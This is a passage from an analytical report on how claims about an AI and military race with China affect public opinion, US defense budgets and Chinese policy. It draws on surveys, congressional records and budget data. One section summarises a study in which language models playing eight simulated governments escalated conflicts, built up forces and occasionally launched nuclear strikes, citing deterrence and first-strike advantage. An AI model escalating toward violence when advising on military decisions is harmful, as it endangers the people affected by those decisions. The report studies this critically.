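| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Risk of war (Musk) | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity (Hawking) | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The call to stay ahead of China did not raise support for military AI. Only the message with Musk's warning had a clear effect. It lowered average agreement with the investment statement from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 to 2. Zhang and Dafoe describe this as a 27 percent fall, which makes the change sound larger than it was.

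Even this effect might be due to chance. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons. If none of the messages had any effect, at least one comparison would still look statistically significant roughly one time in four. It is also odd that Hawking's version, which contained the same warning about losing control, had no such effect.

The larger problem is that everyone, including the control group, read about an arms race and billions of dollars of investment. The experiment therefore measures only what a patriotic appeal or a warning adds to that framing. Testing the race framing itself would require another group that read about AI without any mention of a race.

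### Do people give up AI rules to beat China?

Many Americans already believe that China is ahead. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked some Americans to rate China's AI research and others to rate their own country's. Fifty-three percent of the first group rated Chinese research above average or the best in the world, and 46 percent of the second group said the same of American research. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Americans were three times as likely to say China was more advanced as to say the United States was, though many weren't sure. This belief has little to do with spending, since American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones.

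Thinking about China may make some people want faster AI development. America's New Majority Project, a political advocacy group, asked Americans the same question before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Afterwards, 33 percent wanted policies to develop AI as quickly as possible, an increase of 14 percent, which probably means 14 percentage points. But the poll had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China, and some people may have changed their answer because they guessed the poll's purpose.

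In other polls, respondents choose between regulating AI and staying competitive. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules in April 2026, even if China might take the lead. The firm's March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters had a similar result when the trade-off was that American companies would become less competitive. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, even with China in the question. These polls measure which goal people put first, but to measure how much mentioning China changes the answers, a pollster would have to leave it out for a random half of the sample.

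Two surveys tested support for regulation against opposing arguments. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, paired most policies with the strongest objection to them and worded several questions in more than one way. Support for oversight held up across the wordings. In August 2025, CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Majorities in both parties still supported five proposals for regulating AI and a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. That survey sampled 1,202 adults, according to its questionnaire, Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

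People can also want their country to lead in AI while wanting shared rules for it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that Americans considered US dominance in AI very important and strongly disliked the idea of Chinese dominance, yet preferred that multinational bodies and public-private partnerships govern the technology. Zhang and Dafoe's earlier results suggested the same, since their participants' answers about investing in military AI were almost unrelated to their answers about cooperating with China (a correlation of −0.05).

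The preference for international rules extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people compare policies whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature matters. On average across seven countries, people preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was modest for AI in workplaces and policing, but stronger for military AI, the area where politicians most often talk about a race. However, people who favor a treaty in the abstract may not support one if they doubt the other side will comply. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 74 percent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with agreements that limit AI.

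### Telling people what governments spend

Showing people correct figures for their own country's military budget can sharply reduce support for raising it. In May 2025, YouGov's *Budget Experiment* (2025) showed a random half of 1,149 Americans a chart of the federal budget by agency. The chart listed defense at $848 billion and the next largest agency, Veterans Affairs, at $129 billion.

| Defense funding should be | Saw the chart | Did not see it |
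|---|---|---|
| Increased | 18% | 36% |
| Kept the same | 35% | 33% |
| Decreased | 39% | 15% |
| Not sure | 9% | 15% |

Support for more education funding rose from 47 to 57 percent, so the chart did not turn people against spending in general. They seem to have reacted to how large defense spending looked compared with everything else.

But the chart has the same kind of problem as many spending claims. It shows $129 billion for Veterans Affairs, less than half of what that department spends in a year, apparently because it leaves out benefits that the government pays without a yearly vote. Defense is more than half of the chart's total but about an eighth of all federal spending. A chart that included Social Security and Medicare would probably have had a weaker effect.

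Experiments in Germany had similar results. Telling people how much was currently spent strongly reduced their support for public spending in several areas, including defense. For schools, the researchers had first asked people to estimate current spending, and the effect was largest among those whose estimates were too low. This suggests people were correcting a mistake, not just reacting to the mention of money.

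Such mistakes can be huge. According to IGC (2026), a research center at Florida State University, Americans typically guess that foreign aid takes 20 to 25 percent of the federal budget and say it should take about 10 percent. The real share is about 1 percent or less, so the level they prefer, which they think is a large cut, would be at least a tenfold increase.

Information about a threat can instead raise support for military spending. In January and February 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, researchers surveyed 1,544 Italians. A random half read a news article about how such an invasion could draw in Italy and whether Italy was prepared. The article was written for the experiment but based on real statements. It raised support for military spending by 0.19 standard deviations. If answers followed a bell curve, that would move a person from the 50th percentile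 of support to about the 58th.

The article also made people 11 to 16 percent less likely to choose military cuts as a way to reduce Italy's debt. Military cuts remained popular, however, and those who turned against them mostly chose neither higher taxes nor cuts elsewhere, which would leave the debt as it was.

The American chart lowered support for defense spending by about 64 percent of a standard deviation, leaving out people who weren't sure. That is more than three times the Italian effect. The countries, questions and answer scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a budget figure can change opinions at least as much as an alarming article.

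Neither experiment gave people a figure for a rival's spending. A 2026 study came closer. American voters learned about different kinds of military developments and then answered questions about US military spending. They paid particular attention to foreign build-ups in cyber capabilities. Some weighed the information carefully, while others relied on mental shortcuts.

The effect of telling people the correct figure for China's military spending would probably depend on what they believed before. Someone who thought China outspent the United States might want a smaller American budget after learning that China spends little more than a third as much, while someone who had guessed a tenth might want a larger one. A good experiment would therefore ask participants to guess first, then show different groups the American figure, the Chinese figure, both or neither. Another group could read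 an inflated Chinese figure and be given the correct one at the end of the survey.

### Officials and legislators

Officials know more than the public, so a budget chart would hardly surprise a member of an armed services committee.

Powers and Strange (2023) compared the public with staff at American foreign policy think tanks, who are among the people who write and interpret spending estimates. Both groups read about an imaginary rising power whose foreign aid and investment either supported or challenged the international order. Supportive behavior generally made the country seem less threatening than supportive statements did. If Chinese analysts judge the United States in the same way, they will pay more attention to what the Pentagon buys than to what senators say. But the experiment tested whether aid reassures people, and they may respond differently to weapons that alarm them.

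Two experiments with legislators suggest that claims about rivals' spending could affect policy indirectly, through public opinion. In Israel, researchers asked legislators about a possible attack on terrorist bases, after telling some that more than 75 percent of voters favored it and others that more than 75 percent opposed it. In a British experiment, legislators received information about public opinion on projecting military power in the South China Sea. In both experiments, the information changed which policies the legislators said they supported. An exaggerated figure could therefore influence a legislator who knows that it is wrong but thinks that voters believe it. However, these experiments dealt with the use of force, and budget decisions involve many more interests, such as jobs at a local shipyard.

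### Language models and role-players as governments

Unlike surveys, simulations let researchers watch a whole contest, including the rival's response. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models play the governments of eight imaginary countries. In each simulation, a single model, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, controlled all eight. On each of 14 simulated days, it could choose up to three actions per country, besides sending messages. The 27 options ranged from trade agreements and disarmament to nuclear attack.

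All five models escalated in some form, most of them even when the simulation began without a conflict. They tended to build up their forces against each other, although they could have disarmed, and in rare cases launched nuclear weapons. Some of the reasoning they produced cited deterrence or the advantages of striking first.

The instructions may have encouraged some of this by describing some countries as wanting to change the world order. Rivera and colleagues warn that details of the instructions probably affected the results. The models date from 2023, and current ones may behave differently. Most importantly, the experiment did not vary what the countries heard about each other's budgets, so it shows that simulated governments can race but not that spending claims make them do so.

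Researchers could easily adapt this design by running the simulation hundreds of times and exaggerating one country's military budget in a random half of the runs. The results would be useful to governments that consult language models about military plans, a use the Pentagon was already testing in 2023. They would be weaker evidence about human leaders, because language models learn from human writing, including a great deal about arms races.

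Human players have tended to compete too. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which teams represent governments and technology companies developing advanced AI. Companies usually ended up racing each other. They emphasized safety to governments but often gave it low priority in their own plans. Teams frequently stole each other's AI models or research secrets, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

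Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when governments imposed it. Even after agreeing to slow down, players struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Yet almost all the good outcomes required coordination. The games also made the facilitators more worried that a race could lead to a direct military conflict.

These findings come from what three facilitators recalled to an independent interviewer, not from a count of what players did in each session. The game starts with conditions that resemble a race, and one of its purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so players may compete because they think that is how to play it. Sessions last less than five hours on average, so players don't have to live with a broken agreement for years. The laboratory experiment by Evdokimov and Garfagnini was a better test of race framing because players received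 different messages.

### From an opinion to a budget

An experiment needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the Italian one. Zhang and Dafoe had about 500 per group, so they could easily have missed a weaker effect of the call to stay ahead of China. Two recent experiments on support for international AI cooperation found no significant effect of their messages, but they had only 39 and 40 participants. Experiments that small would usually miss an effect less than about three times as large as the Italian one.

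Effects also fade, but not always quickly. In *Beliefs About Public Debt and the Demand for Government Spending*, Roth, Settele and Wohlfart (2020) found that telling Americans how large the national debt was lowered their support for government spending, and that the effect was still present four weeks later. In a Chinese experiment, television news from government-controlled media moved viewers toward the government's position on domestic and foreign policy for up to 48 hours. A budget takes many months to pass. Experiments usually present a claim once, but politicians can repeat it throughout those months.

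The Italian researchers could check their result against real events because they asked 86 percent of the people who had not read the article the same questions again after the invasion. These people had become more supportive of military spending, but the change was smaller than the article's effect. In an experiment, everyone reads the message just before answering, whereas in ordinary life many people miss it or have other things on their minds.

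Suppose a claim raises support for military spending by 6 percentage points among people who hear it. If a quarter of voters hear it and half of the effect fades before the legislature votes, overall public support will be only 0.75 points higher by then. Repetition could make the effect larger, while opponents could reduce it by pointing out how much their own country already spends. Most of these experiments tested one message at a time, so they can't show which side would persuade more people.

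Public opinion and military spending tend to move together, but politicians can influence opinion or get around it as well as follow it. American officials learned after 2014 that Italy was planning warships and did not intend to report their cost to NATO, because the spending would have been hard to defend at home. In the United States, only 36 percent of the people who had not seen YouGov's chart in May 2025 wanted more money for defense, but about a year later the administration requested a 50 percent increase.

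## How race claims have been used in United States policy

American executives and officials have warned of an AI race with China since at least 2017. A national commission, an AI Action Plan, a Pentagon AI strategy and a request for a $1.5 trillion military budget all came after such warnings. In some cases, documents show that the warnings influenced these decisions, while in others the only evidence is that the warnings came first. Few of the warnings were about how much China spends.

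### How common is race language?

CSET, the Georgetown center that estimated China's AI spending, also searched news articles for a "competition frame", meaning language that presents AI development as a contest between governments or companies. In 2020 it reported that the number of articles using this frame was growing, but that their share of all articles about AI was shrinking.

In *RheFrameDetect*, Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021) used articles from CSET to build software that finds the frame automatically. The articles, dated 2012 to 2019, came from Reuters, Defense One, Foreign Affairs and the LexisNexis news database. Human readers first marked every passage that used the frame. The software then turned each article into numbers that represent its wording and learned which patterns went with the readers' labels.

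Of the 14,072 articles that mentioned AI, 942, or about 7 percent, were labeled as using the frame. Within those articles, only about one paragraph in 14 used it.

The 7 percent depends heavily on definitions. The sample included any article that mentioned AI, so many of the articles may have had little to say about it. The frame was also broad enough to include a sentence about a Chinese company beating Facebook in speech recognition contests, so the share of articles about an *arms* race must have been lower. Two readers agreed on 97 percent of the articles that both labeled, but they would have agreed on about 87 percent if each had picked 7 percent of the articles at random.

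The AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* is a timeline of speeches, reports and laws from November 2017 to September 2023. It has one entry from 2020, ten from 2021 and 17 from the first nine months of 2023. These counts are weak evidence that talk of a race became more common, because the institute, a critic of large technology companies, chose what to include. The timeline is more useful for seeing who used the idea of a race and what they wanted.

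Since then, race language has entered official use in the names of government policies. In 2018 Griffin said that the United States was not yet in an AI arms race. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, and the Pentagon now calls its largest drone program "Drone Dominance". These names do not show whether more than 7 percent of articles about AI now use race framing.

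### Eric Schmidt and the national commission

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. Nine months later Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt later chaired. His warning may have contributed to the commission's creation. But China had announced its ambition to lead the world in AI four months before he spoke, and that could have prompted both the warning and the commission.

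In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged the United States to invest far more in AI, partly because of China. According to the AI Now Institute, the Advancing American AI Act directly cites the commission's recommendations. That citation is much better evidence of the commission's influence than the law's timing alone.

However, the act mostly concerns how federal agencies buy and use AI. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025, but the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI for fiscal 2024. The government followed the commission's advice on organization more closely than its advice on money.

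Schmidt's forecast was about ability, not spending, and it was partly right. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. But American models were still slightly ahead in early 2025, when he had expected China to lead.

### DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled some of the best American models at reasoning. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry.

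Spending claims usually present a rival as dangerous because it spends so much, but in one of the biggest scares of the AI competition, investors were alarmed by how little DeepSeek seemed to have spent. The company had put the cost of training an earlier model at less than $6 million, a figure that left out research, staff and the purchase of chips.

Two of the most important American AI policies of 2025 came before the panic over DeepSeek's model, so they were not responses to it. Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in data centers, on January 21. On January 23 he signed the order that called for an AI Action Plan. The model was already public by then.

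AI companies used the race with China to argue for what they wanted in the plan. In March 2025 submissions quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition. The finished plan called for fewer regulations and faster construction of data centers, which suited the companies. The submissions may have affected details of the plan, but the administration had already chosen its direction in January, when it ordered officials to remove barriers to American AI.

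### The Pentagon's AI strategy

The Pentagon has used race framing to justify a budget request. In January 2026 it issued a new AI strategy that included a set of "pace-setting projects", meant to show how fast it could put AI to use. Three months later it asked Congress for $500 million for the projects, explaining that they would demonstrate the pace and focus it needs "to stay ahead of our adversaries".

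The money would pay for AI to help with intelligence reports, cyber operations, manufacturing and maintenance. The request is explicitly tied to the race framing, but it accounts for only $500 million of the $350 billion package.

### The $1.5 trillion request

Trump called for a $1.5 trillion military budget in January 2026. He spoke of dangerous times, but also wrote that he would have stayed at $1 trillion without the revenue from his tariffs. If he meant that, the increase depended on having the money, not on an estimate of Chinese spending.

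The formal request followed in April. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts the Pentagon's part at $1.45 trillion. The rest of the $1.5 trillion is for defense work elsewhere in the government, such as nuclear weapons. The Pentagon wanted $1.1 trillion through the regular yearly spending bills and $350 billion as "mandatory" spending, which Congress would approve separately. Republicans could pass the mandatory part without Democratic votes through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

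The table shows what the $350 billion was for and the main reasons the department gave.

| Part of the mandatory request | Amount | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Defense industry | $113.1 billion | Reliance on foreign suppliers, too little factory capacity |
| New technology and autonomy | $102.5 billion | Lessons from recent wars, scattered computing, staying ahead of adversaries |
| Munitions | $47.0 billion | Depleted stockpiles |
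| Housing, facilities and schooling | $36.0 billion | Barracks and other buildings in poor condition |
| Missile defense, ships, aircraft and space | $51.3 billion | Missile threats, shipyard capacity, modernization |

In its explanations, the department never names China or states what any rival spends, and refers only to "adversaries" in general. Some items still clearly concern China. For example, the largest part includes $48.7 billion for critical minerals such as rare earths, which China dominates. But this funding reflects a fear that China could cut off supplies, and that fear would exist even if China's military budget were small.

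An overview of this kind mainly lists what the money would buy, so the lack of a comparison does not prove that Chinese spending played no part. Officials may have relied on classified estimates, and they did make spending claims elsewhere. The Pentagon's AI chief said China was investing $300 billion in energy and computing for AI, and the request included $46 billion for AI computing. This is the closest match between a spending claim and an item in the request, but it shows only how an official defended the item, not why the department wanted it.

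Most of the other money for new technology, $53.6 billion, was for Drone Dominance. Of this, $16.9 billion would buy unmanned systems and $14.4 billion would go to defenses against drones. The rest would fund logistics, software that lets drones work together, and operator training.

### How Congress responded

Leading Republicans doubted the mandatory part from the start. In June 2026 Senators Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, who have senior roles in writing the Senate's spending bills, questioned whether another reconciliation bill with defense money could pass (Insinna, 2026, *'Not an option'*). A day later House appropriators released a regular defense bill of $1 trillion (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*).

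In July a House reconciliation plan offered $73 billion for the Pentagon and intelligence agencies, about a fifth of the amount requested. Supporters of higher military spending wanted Congress "to go much bigger", according to *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push* (Sivak and Touchberry, 2026).

In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion through reconciliation to increase the stock of autonomous weapons from thousands to millions, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). Oliverio treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance. But the Pentagon's overview places the $53.6 billion in the mandatory request, so Hegseth was probably asking for the same money.

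Democrats then won both chambers in the November election. According to McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option, and the presumed next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about a $1 trillion cap. On November 18 the current chair, Republican Mike Rogers, also ruled out the $350 billion, according to The Hill's *Top Republican says $350 billion defense reconciliation topline is ‘not gonna happen’* (2026).

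Rogers said any bill that could still pass would have to be smaller and fill a "hole in the defense budget" left by Venezuela and Iran, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He was referring to the cost of recent American military operations, not a race with China. Santaliz reported in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (2026) that many other Republicans did not want to spend their last weeks in power adding to the national debt.

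That week the Senate's appropriators included in their bill nearly $69 billion of the money the administration had requested as mandatory spending, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. But the bill's total of $1,072.7 billion is almost exactly what the president had requested for the same accounts in the regular budget, so the committee made room for the $69 billion by providing less than he requested for other things.

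The committee's choice of which programs to rescue is a useful test of how well race claims work. Officials make these claims most often when defending drone and AI programs, so if the claims persuaded the senators, these programs should have done well.

| Program | Mandatory request | In the Senate committee's regular bill | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New multiyear munitions contracts | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion | 94% |
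| Golden Dome missile defense | $17.5 billion | $9.4 billion | 54% |
| F-35 fighters | $13.0 billion | $5.7 billion | 44% |
| Drones and counter-drone systems | $53.6 billion | At most $6.2 billion | At most 12% |

The Pentagon had requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, but the $6.2 billion includes only an extra $3 billion for it. Munitions, Golden Dome and the F-35 seem to account for about $56 billion of the $69 billion. That leaves only about $13 billion for everything else, so the $69 billion can include only a fraction of the $46 billion for AI computing.

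The comparison is rough because the Pentagon described Drone Dominance as a multiyear investment, and the $6.2 billion may include money from the regular request. The senators also objected to how the administration wanted to pay for these programs. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they argued that none of their priorities, including drones, could succeed through "one-time infusions of cash alone". Almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation law, the government had committed only half of the defense money in it. The committee also warned that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the success of Golden Dome, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*.

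This objection applied equally to munitions, but the committee rescued almost all of that money. Missile makers already had production lines, and the wars of 2026 had shown that stocks were low. The drone program required the Pentagon to build a much larger organization, and talk of a race was not enough to make up for this.

The senators named China first in a list of four "increasingly aligned adversaries", with Russia, Iran and North Korea. But their main financial argument was about the defense budget's share of US GDP, not Chinese spending. Even with their bill, the budget would be only 3.22 percent of GDP, below the Cold War average and the 5 percent that Trump wants from NATO allies. China looks much less threatening by that measure, since its announced budget is about 1.4 percent of its GDP.

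Some senators seemed more willing to reorganize the military for a robot race than to pay for one. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a new military command for robot warfare, led by a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Schmidt's commission had also succeeded more with organization than with money. A new command could speed up deployment without a larger budget, but the proposal is still several steps from becoming law.

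Trump made his greatly exaggerated $4 trillion claim on December 2, two weeks after Rogers had ruled out the $350 billion. Two days later, Trump asked Congress to approve the full request by the end of the year but gave no breakdown of the spending, Prokerala reported. After the year ended, Republicans would need Democratic votes, The Korea Times noted. The most extreme spending claim came when the request was in trouble, which suggests that the need for money led to the claim.

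If Congress passed only the Senate committee's bill, its total would be 7 percent higher, before adjusting for inflation, than the $1 trillion Trump said he signed for the previous year. The bill leaves out military construction and nuclear weapons, so the full increase would probably be somewhat larger. Spending would grow fast, but at a rate much closer to Wallace's normal range than the 50 percent increase Trump requested.

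### Wars, lobbying and better technology

The wars explain part of the request. For example, the Department of War wanted $4.8 billion for 373 interceptors for its THAAD missile defense system, partly to replace those it had used in the past year. It also said its plan to buy small attack drones in large numbers builds on "lessons learned from recent conflicts".

US demand for drones is harder to attribute to a single cause than demand for interceptors. The war in Ukraine may explain why the Pentagon wants drones, because it showed what cheap ones can do. But the United States could have learned that lesson and bought only a few thousand. A plan for millions makes more sense for a long war against a large industrial power, most obviously China, so rivalry with China may explain the size of the plan.

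Companies have also lobbied for more spending. In July 2023 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told the House Armed Services Committee that the United States needed to spend more on its military to compete with China, according to the AI Now Institute. That month Alexander Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, described AI as "an arms race of a different kind". Both companies sell to the Pentagon, so they had an interest in larger budgets.

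A company's interest in a policy does not show that it influenced the policy, though. Better evidence would be an item that entered the budget after a company proposed it, along with records of the company's meetings with officials. The Senate bill favored missiles and fighters over drones, which suggests that the newer companies have limited power. Successful lobbying by established arms makers could also explain that result.

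Technical progress could have raised spending on AI even without a rival. In its case for the $46 billion, the Pentagon said it was buying AI chips inefficiently, in small, disconnected clusters, a problem any large organization could have. American companies are already spending several times the $139 billion that Rhodium expects from their Chinese counterparts this year, and they compete for customers whether or not there is a military race. However, most of them do not have to plan for a war with China, so commercial demand can't explain how much computing the Pentagon thinks it needs.

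### Do race claims weaken regulation?

Race claims can speed up a competition without raising any budget if they persuade governments to drop safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up oversight of AI to stay ahead. If every country does so, they all become less safe and none gains a lasting lead. This resembles the security dilemma, except that countries remove safeguards instead of adding weapons.

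American companies have used race claims to oppose many kinds of rules. The AI Now Institute lists Mark Zuckerberg's warning in 2018 that privacy rights would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones, and Sheryl Sandberg's similar argument against antitrust action a year later. In September 2021, 12 former security officials wrote that antitrust law would help China. Their ties to large technology companies emerged a week later. In 2023 Senator Mike Rounds and an executive at Palantir argued that a pause in AI development would help competitors such as China.

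Race claims have not always persuaded Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation after supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump pursued the same aim by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Abiri argues that dropping rules makes strategic sense only under three assumptions. One is that the resulting lead will last, which he doubts because Chinese models have been catching up quickly. This is a good argument about the quality of models, but countries whose models get similar test scores can still differ greatly in computing power, and computing power limits how many copies of a model a military can run.

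He also disputes the assumption that regulation slows companies down much. He argues that good rules often encourage innovation, and says that environmental standards created the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. Both companies also received government subsidies, so they are poor evidence for the effect of standards alone. A research review he cites finds that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness, which supports the weaker claim that good rules need not harm companies much.

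The remaining assumption is that moving faster makes a country safer overall. Abiri expects weak rules to expose countries first to cyberattacks and disinformation, then to biological weapons that small groups could build with AI, and eventually to AI that people can't control. The country in the lead would face these dangers too. But some rules may do little to prevent these dangers, so the dangers don't justify every rule.

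People who want a faster military can reply that some rules do slow the military down. The armed forces spent all of fiscal 2025 under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly extends the previous year's budget and makes it hard to start new programs. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained about slow purchases of new technology, and the Pentagon requested $1.9 billion to modernize its purchasing. These problems would be worth fixing even if China were not competing.

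They are problems with budgeting and purchasing, however, so they don't justify removing rules on privacy or AI safety. Weapons testing is a harder case, because it protects soldiers but also takes time. The V-22's developers saved time by skipping tests, but after the fatal crash the military had to study the problem those tests would have covered.

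## How China and other states have responded

Congress turned down most of the extra money that Trump requested for 2027, but Chinese planners could still read the request and the speeches supporting it. If they respond to such statements, claims about an arms race can speed up the competition even without increasing the American budget. This is hard to test because American statements usually come with new weapons or trade restrictions, and China may be responding to those instead.

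### The Third Offset Strategy and AlphaGo

In November 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced an effort that became known as the Third Offset Strategy. Twice during the Cold War, the Pentagon had used better technology to counter larger Soviet forces, first with nuclear weapons and later with stealth aircraft and precision weapons. This time it planned to rely on machine learning, autonomous weapons, and teams of people and machines.

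In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, writes that PLA academics and strategists followed the American offset strategy from the start. One article in the China Youth Daily was titled "Whom the New U.S. 'Offset Strategy' Seeks to Offset". *杀手锏 and 跨越发展* (roughly, "trump cards and leapfrogging"), published in The Strategy Bridge, reports that by 2017 the PLA was worried the strategy would succeed. Kania concludes that the strategy intensified China's efforts to modernize.

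Chinese officers began writing about the planned weapons before most of the weapons existed, so in a sense they were reacting to words. But foreign militaries can learn much more about what they may have to face in ten years from a Pentagon plan than from a senator's claim that China spends $700 billion.

Kania writes that the Pentagon adopted its plan because China and Russia were catching up in battle networks and in weapons that could keep American forces at a distance. The plan then prompted more Chinese work.

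In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The next month a Chinese military journal published a summary of a workshop on what the match meant for military command. In August the Joint Staff Department, which helps run the PLA, wrote that the match had shown AI's great potential for command and war games. AlphaGo's later victory over a Chinese champion in 2017, which The Conversation describes as China's "Sputnik moment", came only about two months before China published its national AI plan, too late to have prompted it.

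AlphaGo, a company's demonstration of its software, got the PLA's attention without American officials having to say anything about a race. Kania thinks the first steps toward an American national AI strategy, published in October 2016, also made Beijing more afraid of falling behind.

China's plan followed in July 2017 and aimed to make the country the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030. In English translation, the plan states that AI "has become a new focus of international competition" and that the major developed countries are treating it as a major strategy. That October, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the PLA should speed up "intelligentization", its term for building AI into every part of warfare. Concern about China then contributed to the American AI Initiative of February 2019.

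This sequence has most of the steps in a self-reinforcing race, and an official Chinese document refers to foreign plans. But the Chinese texts respond to strategies and technical achievements, and none mentions an American claim about how much China spends.

China might have done much of this anyway. Its state-run 863 Plan had supported AI-related research since the late 1980s, around the time of Japan's Fifth Generation project and DARPA's response to it. Xi called for military innovation in August 2014, before Hagel's announcement. But Robert Work, who soon became the Pentagon's second-ranking official, had co-written a paper on robotic warfare that January. Kania says only that AlphaGo catalyzed state support "to some extent". American plans and Western technology probably led Beijing to give AI higher priority sooner, but nobody has measured the size of their effect.

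### Chip controls

Trade restrictions are easier to study because they take effect on a known date. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. But rhetoric accompanied these restrictions too, and the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a speech that fall by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, set the stage for two years of them. In April 2025 Washington also blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier rules.

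The growth of China's main semiconductor fund gives a rough estimate of the effect of US export controls. The fund's first phase, in 2014, had about 139 billion yuan. The second, in 2019, had 204 billion, 47 percent more than the first, and the third, in 2024, had 344 billion, 69 percent more than the second. If the third phase had also been 47 percent larger, it would have had about 300 billion, so by this comparison the controls added about 44 billion yuan ($6 billion).

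That estimate is probably too low, since the second phase already followed American sanctions on the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei. The sums are also the fund's capital, not its yearly spending. The 2022 controls gave Beijing a stronger reason to hurry, but they can't have created its wish for its own chip industry, because the fund began eight years earlier.

China also responded when the United States extended its chip controls on December 2, 2024. The next day it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have many military uses. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls this pattern a "snowball effect", in which harsher American measures make China look for leverage. This can happen without any claims about military spending. Fear of bans like China's helps explain the Pentagon's request for critical minerals.

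In July 2025 the United States decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said on television that China was not getting America's best chips, its second best or even its third best. The Financial Times reported the next month that senior Chinese officials found his remarks insulting, and that regulators responded by discouraging companies from buying the H20. The United States was relaxing its policy, so the policy itself does not explain this reaction.

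But Beijing had other reasons to turn against the chip. It already wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and it had summoned Nvidia over an alleged security flaw, which Nvidia denied. According to a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), the dispute would probably lead to bans on government purchases and a harder push for self-sufficiency. Lutnick may have given Beijing an occasion for a decision it would have made anyway.

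### China's steady budget growth

If American rhetoric strongly affected China's total military spending, the budget should have grown faster as the rhetoric became harsher. The table shows the budget growth Beijing announced each March, not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Announced growth | American policy that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 12.2% | Third Offset Strategy (November) |
| 2015 | 10.1% | |
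| 2016 | 7.6% | First national AI research plan (October) |
| 2017 | 7.0% | |
| 2018 | 8.1% | Pentagon strategy puts competition with China and Russia first (January) |
| 2019 | 7.5% | Sanctions on Huawei (May) |
| 2020 | 6.6% | |
| 2021 | 6.8% | AI commission's final report (March) |
| 2022 | 7.1% | Chip controls (October) |
| 2023 | 7.2% | |
| 2024 | 7.2% | Wider chip controls (December) |
| 2025 | 7.2% | AI Action Plan (July) |
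| 2026 | about 7% | $1.5 trillion request |

Growth in China's defense budget slowed sharply in the years after the Pentagon announced the Third Offset, and has stayed between 6.6 and 8.1 percent a year since 2016. The growth rate rose sizably only in 2018, two months after the Pentagon made competition with China and Russia its main concern. That rise added about 11 billion yuan, or less than $2 billion, to the budget, and growth slowed again the next year despite a trade war.

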